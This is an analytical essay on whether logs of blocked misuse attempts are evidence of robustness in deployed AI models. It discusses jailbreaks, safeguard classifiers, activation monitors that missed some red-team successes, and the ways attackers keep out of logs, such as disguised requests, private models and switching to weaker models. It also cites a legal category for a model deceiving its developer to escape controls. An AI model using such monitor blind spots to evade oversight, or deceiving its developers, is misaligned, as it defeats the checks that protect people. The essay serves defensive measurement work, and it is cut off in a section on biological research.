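# Logs of attempted misuse as evidence of how robust deployed AI models are

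## What is recorded when someone tries to misuse a deployed AI model?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large AI models on their own computers and sell access to them through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests directly). Most use is ordinary, but some users want help that the companies forbid, such as malicious software, a fraud scheme or instructions for a weapon. The misuse log consists of the requests, replies, automated scores and account data that the companies store and can use to identify such attempts. For counting purposes, an attempt is one request or a linked series of requests meant to obtain forbidden help.

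Most of the misuse attempts that companies recognise have failed. A long list of these failures may be evidence that a model is robust, meaning that it resists attack. The strength of that evidence depends on how attempts get onto the list and on what people mean by "robust".

### One request, from the keyboard to the published figure

When a user with a paid account asks a model to write a program that steals passwords, the company receives the words, the time and the account they came from, but not the user's purpose. A thief, a security researcher and a bored student can all type the same sentence. Any record of what the thief tried last week on another company's model is held by that other company. When attackers use stolen access keys, the account data point to the victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from the company's investigators,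 describes extortionists who stole a victim's AI access keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The model then answers or declines. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists this refusal training among a hypothetical developer's defences. The training is imperfect. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most or all forbidden questions in a field, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that unlocks a single answer.

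A log can include the model's full reply, but the text alone does not settle whether the reply was useful. Clymer and colleagues propose grading each reply on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The scale is needed because jailbroken answers are often worse than the model's normal ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a hard science test without a jailbreak, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Someone therefore has to decide how helpful a reply must be for the attempt to count as a success, and the number of failures depends on that threshold.

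Another defence is the safeguard classifier, a separate program that scores requests and replies for forbidden content and can stop them. In Clymer and colleagues' design, one classifier checks the request before the model receives it, another checks the reply, and both log what they stop. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic has two stages. A detector that needs very little compute reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing text) and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, whose score is then combined with the detector's. In a trial alongside live traffic in December 2025, the detector passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. The 0.05% is the flag rate, the share of all traffic that a safeguard classifier marks or stops.

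The classifier adds a score and an action to the log. If it rejects a request before the model processes it, there is no reply to store, and nobody learns whether the model would have refused on its own. The entry is then evidence about the defences as a whole, but provides little evidence about the model. A flagged request is also not always an attempt at misuse. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* acknowledges that the company's filters sometimes stop harmless requests and pass harmful ones.

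The number of blocked requests in a log can rise sharply when a developer sets a stricter threshold for blocking, even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI describes this as a deliberately conservative start that causes some friction for harmless users.

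Companies have options besides blocking a request or answering it normally. Anthropic can add instructions behind the scenes that steer the model's reply away from harm, as *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains, and OpenAI lets ChatGPT users retry a prompt on a weaker model. Both companies also adjust their safeguards for particular accounts. Anthropic may make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), its description of the safeguards on its model GPT-6 Astra. A model can therefore answer a prompt from one account and refuse the same prompt from another, so a count of refusals alone combines results from different safeguard settings.

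According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its "abuse monitoring logs" may contain prompts, responses and material derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI normally keeps these logs for a limited period. It excludes content from approved customers with zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them.

Even a complete log does not record how much effort an attacker spent. When Anthropic had people attack an early classifier system, its researchers had to estimate the hours spent by combining the timing of requests with a survey of 69 participants. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives an interval of 3,241 to 7,417 hours. This method relied on cooperative participants, and real attackers will not answer a survey.

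Automated review looks for patterns across messages, because a message may seem harmless by itself while a long conversation, or several conversations, suggest a plan. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) gives this as a reason for monitoring behaviour over time. Anthropic uses a method called hierarchical summarisation, in which a program summarises each interaction and then checks the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. The method can expose a large influence campaign whose individual posts look innocent. However, a thousand requests may then be counted as one attempt, and the summaries omit detail that a later investigator might want.

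At OpenAI, trained staff then assess the flagged conversation or account in context. They may find a violation, escalate the case for closer study, or dismiss it. Their decision adds a human judgement of the user's conduct to the record, which a classifier score cannot provide. But reviewers don't see a conversation that no system flagged unless a lead comes from another source. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* mentions reports from users, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page mentions intelligence partners and open sources.

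The most severe ordinary penalty is an account ban, which cuts off the user's access. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds with a warning or a blocked reply and reserves bans for egregious behaviour, so a count of bans leaves out most detections. It also does not show how many attempts or people were involved, because hundreds of requests may come from one account and one person may hold ten accounts.

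Anthropic's published total of banned accounts was 11.4 million for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million for the previous half-year. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions as well as for misuse, and it gives no breakdown by reason and no count of attempts or successes alongside the total. The nearly eightfold rise therefore does not show whether Claude has become harder to misuse, easier to misuse, or neither.

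### Four outcomes, one of them in the record of failures

Attempts can be counted in four groups, according to whether the person obtained forbidden help and whether the company recognised the attempt as misuse. The numbers below are invented and describe 10,000 attempts.

| | Recognised as misuse | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | A safeguard stopped the request and flagged it: 9,000 | The model declined, but no system flagged the request: 900 |
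| Successful | Investigators found the misuse afterwards: 20 | Undetected success: 80 |

A log of failed attacks fills only the top left cell. An analyst who also has the recognised successes would calculate a success rate of 20 in 9,020, or about 0.2%, when the true rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The company's detection sensitivity, the share of real misuse that its monitoring recognises, is about 90%. That figure is high because failures far outnumber successes, even though the monitoring recognises only 20% of the successes. Some imbalance of this kind is plausible in practice, since a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitoring.

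When an investigator finds an old campaign, its successful attempts move from the right-hand column to the left. Investigators found the cases in Anthropic's 2026 collection this way. The company describes them as its most notable and novel cases, not as typical ones.

A planned test can fill the bottom row more completely, because the testers know which of their attacks worked. In such a test, called red teaming, people or programs are engaged to attack a system and find its weaknesses. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports using red-team attacks to check a monitor that reads a model's activations. An external red team had attacked a system without the monitor and succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 forbidden behaviours. The researchers then ran the monitor over the recorded attacks. It flagged most of the successful ones, but for 16 of the 88 behaviours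 it missed at least one. In live use, with no red team to report them, those would have been undetected successes. The monitor may well miss more when attackers can adapt to it, which these attackers could not do because they had no feedback from it.

### Three quantities called robustness

An analyst with all four cells filled in would still have to decide what to calculate from them, because writers on AI security use "robustness" for at least three different quantities.

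One measure is the average success rate, p = S/N, where N is the number of attempts and S the number that succeed. OpenAI reports a figure of this type for a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every request not refused counts as a success, p on that set fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The value depends heavily on what N counts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 uses past conversations to forecast about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. Most of those turns are innocent, so the low rate doesn't show how often people who try to get such content succeed.

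Another is the effort to first success, T, which is the least effort, in hours, requests or money, that an attacker of a stated kind needs to obtain forbidden help. Clymer and colleagues go further with a "safeguard evasion cost" curve, which relates the time an attacker spends on evading safeguards to the number of forbidden requests fulfilled. T is the point where this curve first rises above zero. Red teaming is the usual way to estimate T, and the estimate holds only for attackers like the testers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving the red team extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. Some of that effort can be automated. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

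The remaining quantity, V, is 1 if at least one possible attack succeeds and 0 if none does. A single success proves that V = 1, but nobody can try every possible wording, so no number of failures can prove that V = 0.

An invented example shows how far p and T can diverge. In one month, a system receives 1,000,000 attempts. Casual users pasting in old jailbreaks make 999,900 of them, and all of these fail. One skilled attacker makes the other 100 over five hours, failing 90 times and then succeeding with the last ten. The average success rate, p, is 10 in 1,000,000, or one in 100,000, which looks very good. The effort to first success, T, is only 91 requests over an afternoon. If casual attempts increase tenfold the next month and the skilled attacker does the same as before, p drops to about one in a million, but T does not change.

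The rate of successful attacks and the effort needed to find them also diverge in real measurements, though less starkly. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack several versions of their classifier system and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A version with one large classifier and a version with two stages had almost the same rate, 0.00885 and 0.00878 such attacks per thousand attempts. But the average discovery time for the two-stage version was 33 hours, shorter than for the single classifier, where the one attack that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find. The final version had the lowest rate, with one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, but that vulnerability took only 30 hours to find.

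The two-stage version also shows that a run of failed attempts reveals little about V. Participants in the bounty programme, which rewarded people for finding attacks, made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Red-teamers worked on the final version for 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is good evidence that one is hard to find but weak evidence that none exists.

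OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It supports this claim with offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing, but does not cite its misuse logs. Those logs record how real attackers behave over months, pursuing their own aims with their own money at stake, which no test can fully imitate. The question is what an analyst can learn from a record of their failures about the average success rate, the effort a capable attacker needs, and whether a working attack exists.

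## What do the companies' published misuse reports count?

People outside the companies cannot read the misuse logs, only what the companies publish from them, which is mostly descriptions of selected cases and totals of banned accounts. In June 2026 Anthropic also published a statistical study of 832 of its bans. These publications count different things, and none gives the number of attempts, which an analyst would need to calculate a success rate.

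### A case can be one person or 15,000 accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 collection of misuse cases covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It follows editions in March, August and November 2025 and spans seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic labels each actor or group it investigates, and a typical case describes one such actor or group.

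The number of cases cannot be converted into a number of people, accounts or requests, because the cases differ greatly in size. One person with a single account wrote the posts for a political campaign in Kenya. Another person ran a fake-news operation in Bangladesh through 29 accounts. Two linked Iranian surveillance units had 16 accounts between them. A group of Russian developers working on software for a drone swarm had nine accounts but used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely through stolen access keys.

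OpenAI is less exact about the size of its cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) treats what appear to be several deceptive employment campaigns as one case study. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes seven operations, for which OpenAI banned anything from a single account to "a small set" or "a cluster". *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China and does not give the size of either. OpenAI dates these reports by month of publication and sets no common period for the cases in them.

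More recently, OpenAI has published narrower reports more often. In August 2026 it announced bans over a scam campaign based in the Cambodian town of Poipet, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Later that month it published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), about a single cluster of accounts. Its October report covered one Russian and one Iranian campaign, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

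One recent case is much larger than the others. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign to "distil" the model behind ChatGPT. Distilling a model generally means training another model on its answers. The article also calls the accounts 15,000 "users", but a few people can open thousands of accounts.

*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, which Google's threat intelligence group published in January 2025, examines how state-backed hacking groups and influence operations that the company already tracked used its model Gemini. The report's unit is a known group, usually sorted by country, rather than a request. Because the analysts know which group sent the requests, they can find misuse that looked harmless in the chat window, but this method leaves out every attacker Google had not already identified. The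 report mentions a handful of low-effort attempts with publicly available jailbreak prompts, which failed, but does not give the total number of requests these groups made. Google has continued the series under the name *AI Threat Tracker*.

Adding up the cases across editions or companies would count some actors more than once. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described the return of a probably Russian influence operation. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, so the same people may appear in both companies' records.

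Which operations appear in the reports depends partly on chance. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic because an outside investigative group, All Eyes on Wagner, alerted it. OpenAI began one investigation after a lead from Meta. For most of the other cases, Anthropic mentions only its own investigations or detections. To be published, an operation has to attract someone's attention, leave enough evidence for investigators to describe it, and seem notable enough to include. Neither company states how many operations dropped out at each step.

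### Why most published cases are partial successes

The published cases are mostly about users who obtained something from the model. Someone who asks for malware, is refused and gives up leaves investigators little to write about. OpenAI's investigators often confirm an influence operation by finding ChatGPT's text in posts online, which works only if ChatGPT wrote the text. Anthropic's cases include a French advertising agency that used Claude to help fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and a consultant in Mali who used it to build software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The monitoring software kept running after Anthropic banned the account, because it did not need Claude once it was built.

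The companies usually measure the success of an influence operation by its effect in the world. Anthropic rated the network of news sites at two on a six-step scale of public reach because most of its articles drew little visible engagement. In a weapons case from Yemen, the actors test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed. OpenAI could not tell whether one group ever sent the recruitment emails that ChatGPT had drafted for it. These outcomes matter less for an estimate of robustness than whether the model gave forbidden help, since a propaganda campaign can get all the help it asks for and still attract no readers.

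The case reports mention blocked requests, usually in passing. At least seven cases in Anthropic's collection mention refusals, but Anthropic gives a proportion for only one, in which an Iranian was building malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of this person's direct and openly malicious requests, which were the easiest to recognise. The safeguards were less consistent with the other requests, for which Anthropic gives no figure, so the refusal rate for everything this person asked was presumably lower.

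A refusal may also have little effect on the attacker's plans. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI later saw the same user editing status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The logged refusal is fair evidence that the model resisted this request, but OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user came back. Most users who are refused presumably do not later reveal what they did.

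Other replies are hard to sort into blocked and successful. One of the two clusters in OpenAI's June edition asked for a concept for a system to monitor public opinion online. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI describes this reply but doesn't classify it as a success or a failure, and an analyst could reasonably call it either.

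The case reports mostly describe misuse that worked for a while before the company recognised it. They show that some attacks on the models have succeeded and what kinds of people were behind them. But the reports would read much the same whether ten published cases came from a thousand serious attempts or from twelve.

### The 832 banned accounts

The most systematic publication so far is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by three members of Anthropic's staff. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. These were only some of the accounts banned for such activity in that year, chosen because there was enough detail about what the users did to classify it.

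The researchers classified the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard database of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques. They summarized the observed activity of each account, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to entries in the database. They found 13,873 observed actions, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

Each of the 13,873 actions seems to be one technique found in one account's summary, however many times the user asked for it. The total averages 16.7 actions per account, which is close to the 16 distinct techniques used by the median account. Someone who requested the same kind of malware 500 times would then add one to the total, so it is probably not a count of attempts. The published analysis also does not separate the techniques that Claude helped with from those it refused to help with.

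Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: what kind of threat the user poses, how much the model helped with the harm the user wanted, and how much damage the activity caused or could have caused. Traditional cybersecurity formulas multiply such factors, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner who accidentally produces a working piece of attack software while experimenting with a coding tool. Because the beginner has no harmful intent, multiplying would give a score of zero, but adding still counts the danger of what the model made.

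This is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An account can reach the medium tier without any known victim.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. The most common activity was developing malware, which 560 accounts (67%) did. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means working through a network after breaking in. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It scored higher because its operators had set the model up to carry out many stages of the attack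 by itself. The ATT&CK scheme has no entry for that, so counting the techniques in a log can miss what makes an attacker dangerous.

### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

The study's best-known finding is that the share of accounts scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. They acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the increase, but they do not estimate by how much.

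Some evidence suggests a real change in behaviour. Account discovery, the search for valid accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9% between the two halves, and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of attack tools by 12%. Intruders normally look for accounts and copy data after gaining access, so these shifts fit the researchers' view that more attackers now use the model during live operations. The shifts also depend less on the scoring formula than the risk tiers do. But they are modest. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques hardly changed.

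A modest shift in scores could still raise the share of accounts above the line between low and medium risk from 33.5% to 56.1% if many accounts lie close to that line. If the scores in each half follow a bell curve of the same width, the average has to rise by only 0.58 standard deviations to produce this jump. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 10 points, that is about 6 points on the 100-point scale. A small change in attackers' behaviour or in how much the investigators see could cause such a rise.

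Better detection can affect the trend by changing which accounts the company catches and by raising the score of an account whose user behaves as before. The score is a sum that draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers and threat intelligence, so each newly visible sign of harm can add points. If investigators could not find a victim in mid-2025 but could identify one in a similar case in early 2026, the second account might score higher even though both attackers did the same thing.

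Selection could have a similar effect. In an invented example, the company bans 900 cyber attackers in each half-year, of whom 300 are medium risk or higher and 600 are low risk. In the first half, investigators have enough detail to include 150 of the riskier accounts and 300 of the others in the sample, so 33% of it is medium risk or higher. In the second half, they spend more of their time on the worst cases and have enough detail on 210 of the riskier accounts and 165 of the others. The share rises to 56%, although the mix of attackers has not changed.

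The study provides evidence against one version of this explanation, that the sample changed because a growing share of users were on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with an AI agent. Eighty percent of the actors misused Claude Code, and its sessions probably leave detailed traces. However, users of the chat page, the programming interface and the coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, so a change in the mix of products would not explain much of the rise.

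A stronger test would draw accounts at random from all cyber bans and score those from both halves with the same version of the classifiers and the same intelligence. Without that, the trend shows at most that the accounts Anthropic could describe in detail looked more dangerous in the second half. It is plausible that attackers in general also became more dangerous, given the shift towards live operations, but these figures don't show by how much. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, but a sample of accounts chosen for their detail cannot establish that.

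The trend would be weak evidence about robustness even if it were entirely real, because the sample contains only banned accounts and the study has no comparison group of attackers who failed immediately or were never caught. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter companion article, explains that the findings helped the company design safeguards against malware development and mass data theft. The study is better suited to that purpose than to measuring how often attacks succeed.

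### What the transparency pages add

Anthropic's totals of banned accounts cover far more people than the case reports. The company banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025. The 832 accounts in the study are equal to roughly four in every 10,000 of that total, though many of the 2025 bans had nothing to do with cyberattacks. The pages for the last four half-years also give the number of appeals.

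| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The definition behind the first column may have changed. On the pages for late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic describes bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy. From the page for late 2025 on, it also lists breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. If the earlier totals left out bans for those other breaches, part of the growth comes from counting more kinds of bans, but the company may only have described the same practice more fully.

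Appeals offer a rough check on mistaken bans. In early 2026 Anthropic reversed about one in nine of the bans that users appealed, up from one in 30 in the previous half-year. The sudden increase in bans may have caught more innocent users, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of all bans in the period, but that is not the error rate, because no one appealed about 96% of the bans. A fraudster with spare accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may switch to a competitor instead.

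OpenAI does not publish a comparable total for banned accounts, so outsiders cannot compare the two companies even on this crude measure. Its *Trust & transparency* instead gives the number of government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 146 for content, and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material.

Anthropic breaks down a total by detection method only for child-safety reports. Of its 15,079 reports in early 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. This breakdown shows how much a new detector adds to the total. The reports largely concern files that users upload, so they reveal little about jailbreaks, but the same breakdown for cyber or weapons bans would make those totals much easier to interpret. Anthropic also changed its unit of counting, from pieces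 of content in late 2025, when it counted 5,005, to reports in early 2026.

### What the law requires

Companies publish some of these totals because the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report how they moderate content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that removing an item and closing the account behind it count as two actions. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions of service, so the number of "suspensions" includes people who never lost access. The company cautions that the data may not be comparable between services or periods. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* covers only May to December 2025 and the Claude.ai features to which the law applies.

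The Act covers measures such as removing content or restricting an account. When a model declines a request, there is no content to remove and the user keeps the account. These counts therefore appear to exclude ordinary refusals, which probably make up most failed attempts at misuse.

Newer laws on advanced AI require companies to report incidents, and they define an incident by the harm or danger involved. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges developers of frontier models to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The law recognises four kinds:

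- access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, if it leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

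An attempt that a safeguard classifier stops meets none of these definitions. Most of the successful misuse in the companies' own reports would not qualify either, since a romance scam or a network of fake news sites falls far below the threshold for catastrophe. From 2027 the state office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents reported to it, but the summary will not contain a count of attacks.

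The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must record and report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

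A blocked attempt is not a serious incident in this sense. However, the code says that a company reporting a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. Regulators could then learn about failed attacks, but only those connected to an attack that had already done serious harm. Companies send these reports to the authorities and have no duty to publish them.

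## Which attackers never appear in the logs?

Even if companies published a complete count of blocked attempts, it would leave out attackers who succeed without anyone noticing and attackers who never send the company a request that looks like misuse. This is a selection effect, which means that the cases an analyst sees differ systematically from the rest. Survivorship bias is a selection effect in which the outcome of a case determines whether anyone sees it. The standard example is the statistician Abraham Wald's study of damage to military aircraft during the Second World War.

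### Wald's missing planes

There is only poor evidence for the popular story that Abraham Wald corrected American officers who planned to armour bombers where returning planes had the most bullet holes. In the story, he told them to armour the parts without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the only sources on his aircraft work are two short, vague passages in a memoir by Allen Wallis and Wald's own memoranda, and anything beyond them counts as fiction.

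The memoranda, reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), explain how to infer what happened to lost planes, which cannot be examined, from the number of planes sent out and the number of hits on each plane that returned. In one of Wald's hypothetical examples, 400 planes are sent out and 380 return. Of those 380, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five. Wald assumed that hits had brought down the other 20, and that each hit had the same chance of doing so regardless of earlier damage.

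Call q the chance that a plane survives one hit, so that its chance of surviving two hits is q². The 32 planes that returned with one hit are then the survivors of a larger group, 32/q planes, that would have taken exactly one hit if the bullets had been harmless. The 20 planes with two hits are the survivors of 20/q² planes, and so on. Since 80 of the 400 planes took at least one hit, these groups have to add up to 80:

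32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing down the plane. Wald could then work out that, of the 20 planes he had never seen, about 12 fell to their first hit, five to their second and three to later ones.

In another hypothetical example, the engines make up 27% of the plane's surface but have only 19% of the hits on returning planes. If bullets strike each part in proportion to its area, some engine hits are missing from the sample because they brought down the planes. Wald calculated a 39% chance that an engine hit is fatal, compared with 5% for a hit on the fuselage.

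This calculation requires knowing where bullets land on all planes, including the lost ones. Wald suggested working this out from the dispersion of the guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane. It can't be worked out from the returning planes alone, because if all their holes are in one half of the plane, either bullets never strike the other half or every hit there is fatal. When the distribution of hits was unknown, Wald could calculate only a lower bound on the chance of surviving a hit to a given part, by assuming that hits to that part caused all the losses.

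### Where the comparison with misuse logs breaks down

Logs of blocked misuse attempts leave out the attacks that worked, just as a count of the holes in returning planes leaves out the hits that brought planes down. If a kind of attack seldom appears in these logs, it may be rare, or it may work almost every time.

Wald could settle this question because he had information from outside the sample. He knew that 20 planes were missing, and he could find out where bullets tend to land. A company doesn't know how many successful attacks it has overlooked, or how attackers divide their efforts among kinds of request. Wald needed the number of planes that set out to calculate the right-hand side of his equation, and he needed it even for his lower bound.

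The comparison also fails because attackers make choices. Armouring an engine did not change where bullets landed, so an air force that added armour could keep using its old figures on where bullets land. When a company strengthens its safeguards, some attackers go elsewhere, so last month's mix of attackers is a poor guide to this month's. Logs also have no entries for attackers who decided not to try, whereas every plane in Wald's examples was on the mission.

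Wald recognised that a plane's chance of surviving a hit may depend on the type of gun, and that the analyst may not know in what proportions the enemy uses different guns. The mix of attackers matters in the same way for a misuse log. In the invented example below, each novice makes ten attempts with a 1% success rate, and each expert makes one attempt with a 50% success rate.

| | People | Attempts | Successes | Failures |
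|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| Experts | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,100 | 140 | 8,960 |

The overall success rate is about 1.5%, even though experts succeed half the time. Experts supply about 0.6% of the failures and 36% of the successes, so someone who reads the failures will learn far more about novices than about experts. If the number of experts doubles, successes rise from 140 to 190 but failures only from 8,960 to 9,010. If all the experts leave for another company's model, the success rate falls to 1%, although the model is no harder to attack.

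The example assumes that the company recognises every failure. If experts disguise their requests so well that the company recognises only half of the failures they cause, the experts' share of the recorded failures drops to about 0.3%.

### How attackers stay out of the record

Some people never attempt misuse because they expect a refusal or fear that the company will identify them. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. Deterrence is a benefit of safeguards, but logs can't measure it, because someone who decides against an attack leaves no record, just like someone who never considered one. Deterrence also makes the number of failed attacks hard to interpret, because safeguards raise that number when they block attacks and lower it when they discourage them.

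Access controls also keep some attackers out of the logs. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, partly by attacking companies that work with AI developers. Every attempt failed. This is good evidence about the protection around that model, but no evidence about whether the model would have refused the group's requests.

Other attackers move to a weaker or rival model, which is known as displacement. The clearest example in Anthropic's September collection concerns the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Its researchers wanted to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards degraded their attacks, and they eventually switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Attackers' reasons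 are rarely this clear. Fable's log alone would show a series of failures that stopped, as it would if Zhipu had lost interest.

An attacker displaced from one model loses little when a weaker one can do the same job. Days after Fable's release in June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. An attacker who wanted only this help would lose nothing by switching models. The loss is much larger in biology, where Anthropic's assessments found that Fable could give a malicious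 user capabilities not available anywhere else (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Attackers can also use a privately run model, for which no company keeps logs. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models to avoid monitoring. Companies see traces of such work only when the attacker also uses their models. Anthropic found that a Chinese defence researcher was using Claude to build electronic warfare software and had connected that software to a model running on an internal network. The weapons developers in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude.

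Attackers who prepare privately could keep their failures out of the logs as well as their successes. Someone can do the trial and error on a private model and bring only the finished request to the monitored one. If that request works, the company may have no record of a failed attempt by that person, however long the preparation took.

Finally, a request may look legitimate. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that an attacker is not very sophisticated, since skilled attackers can hide their intent. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to seek goods for government and defence customers through price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, each mundane on its own. A China-based studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service,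 and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that investigators sampled, so hardly any of the studio's attempts failed.

Some requests look ordinary because ordinary people wrote them. The Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers as training material. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, so it could collect training material without sending Claude a request.

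### Two biological research cases

Anthropic's collection includes five cases of biological research that could have helped weapons development. The company withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim the scientists meant harm. Two of the cases show how a single attacker or platform can look very different in the logs of different models.

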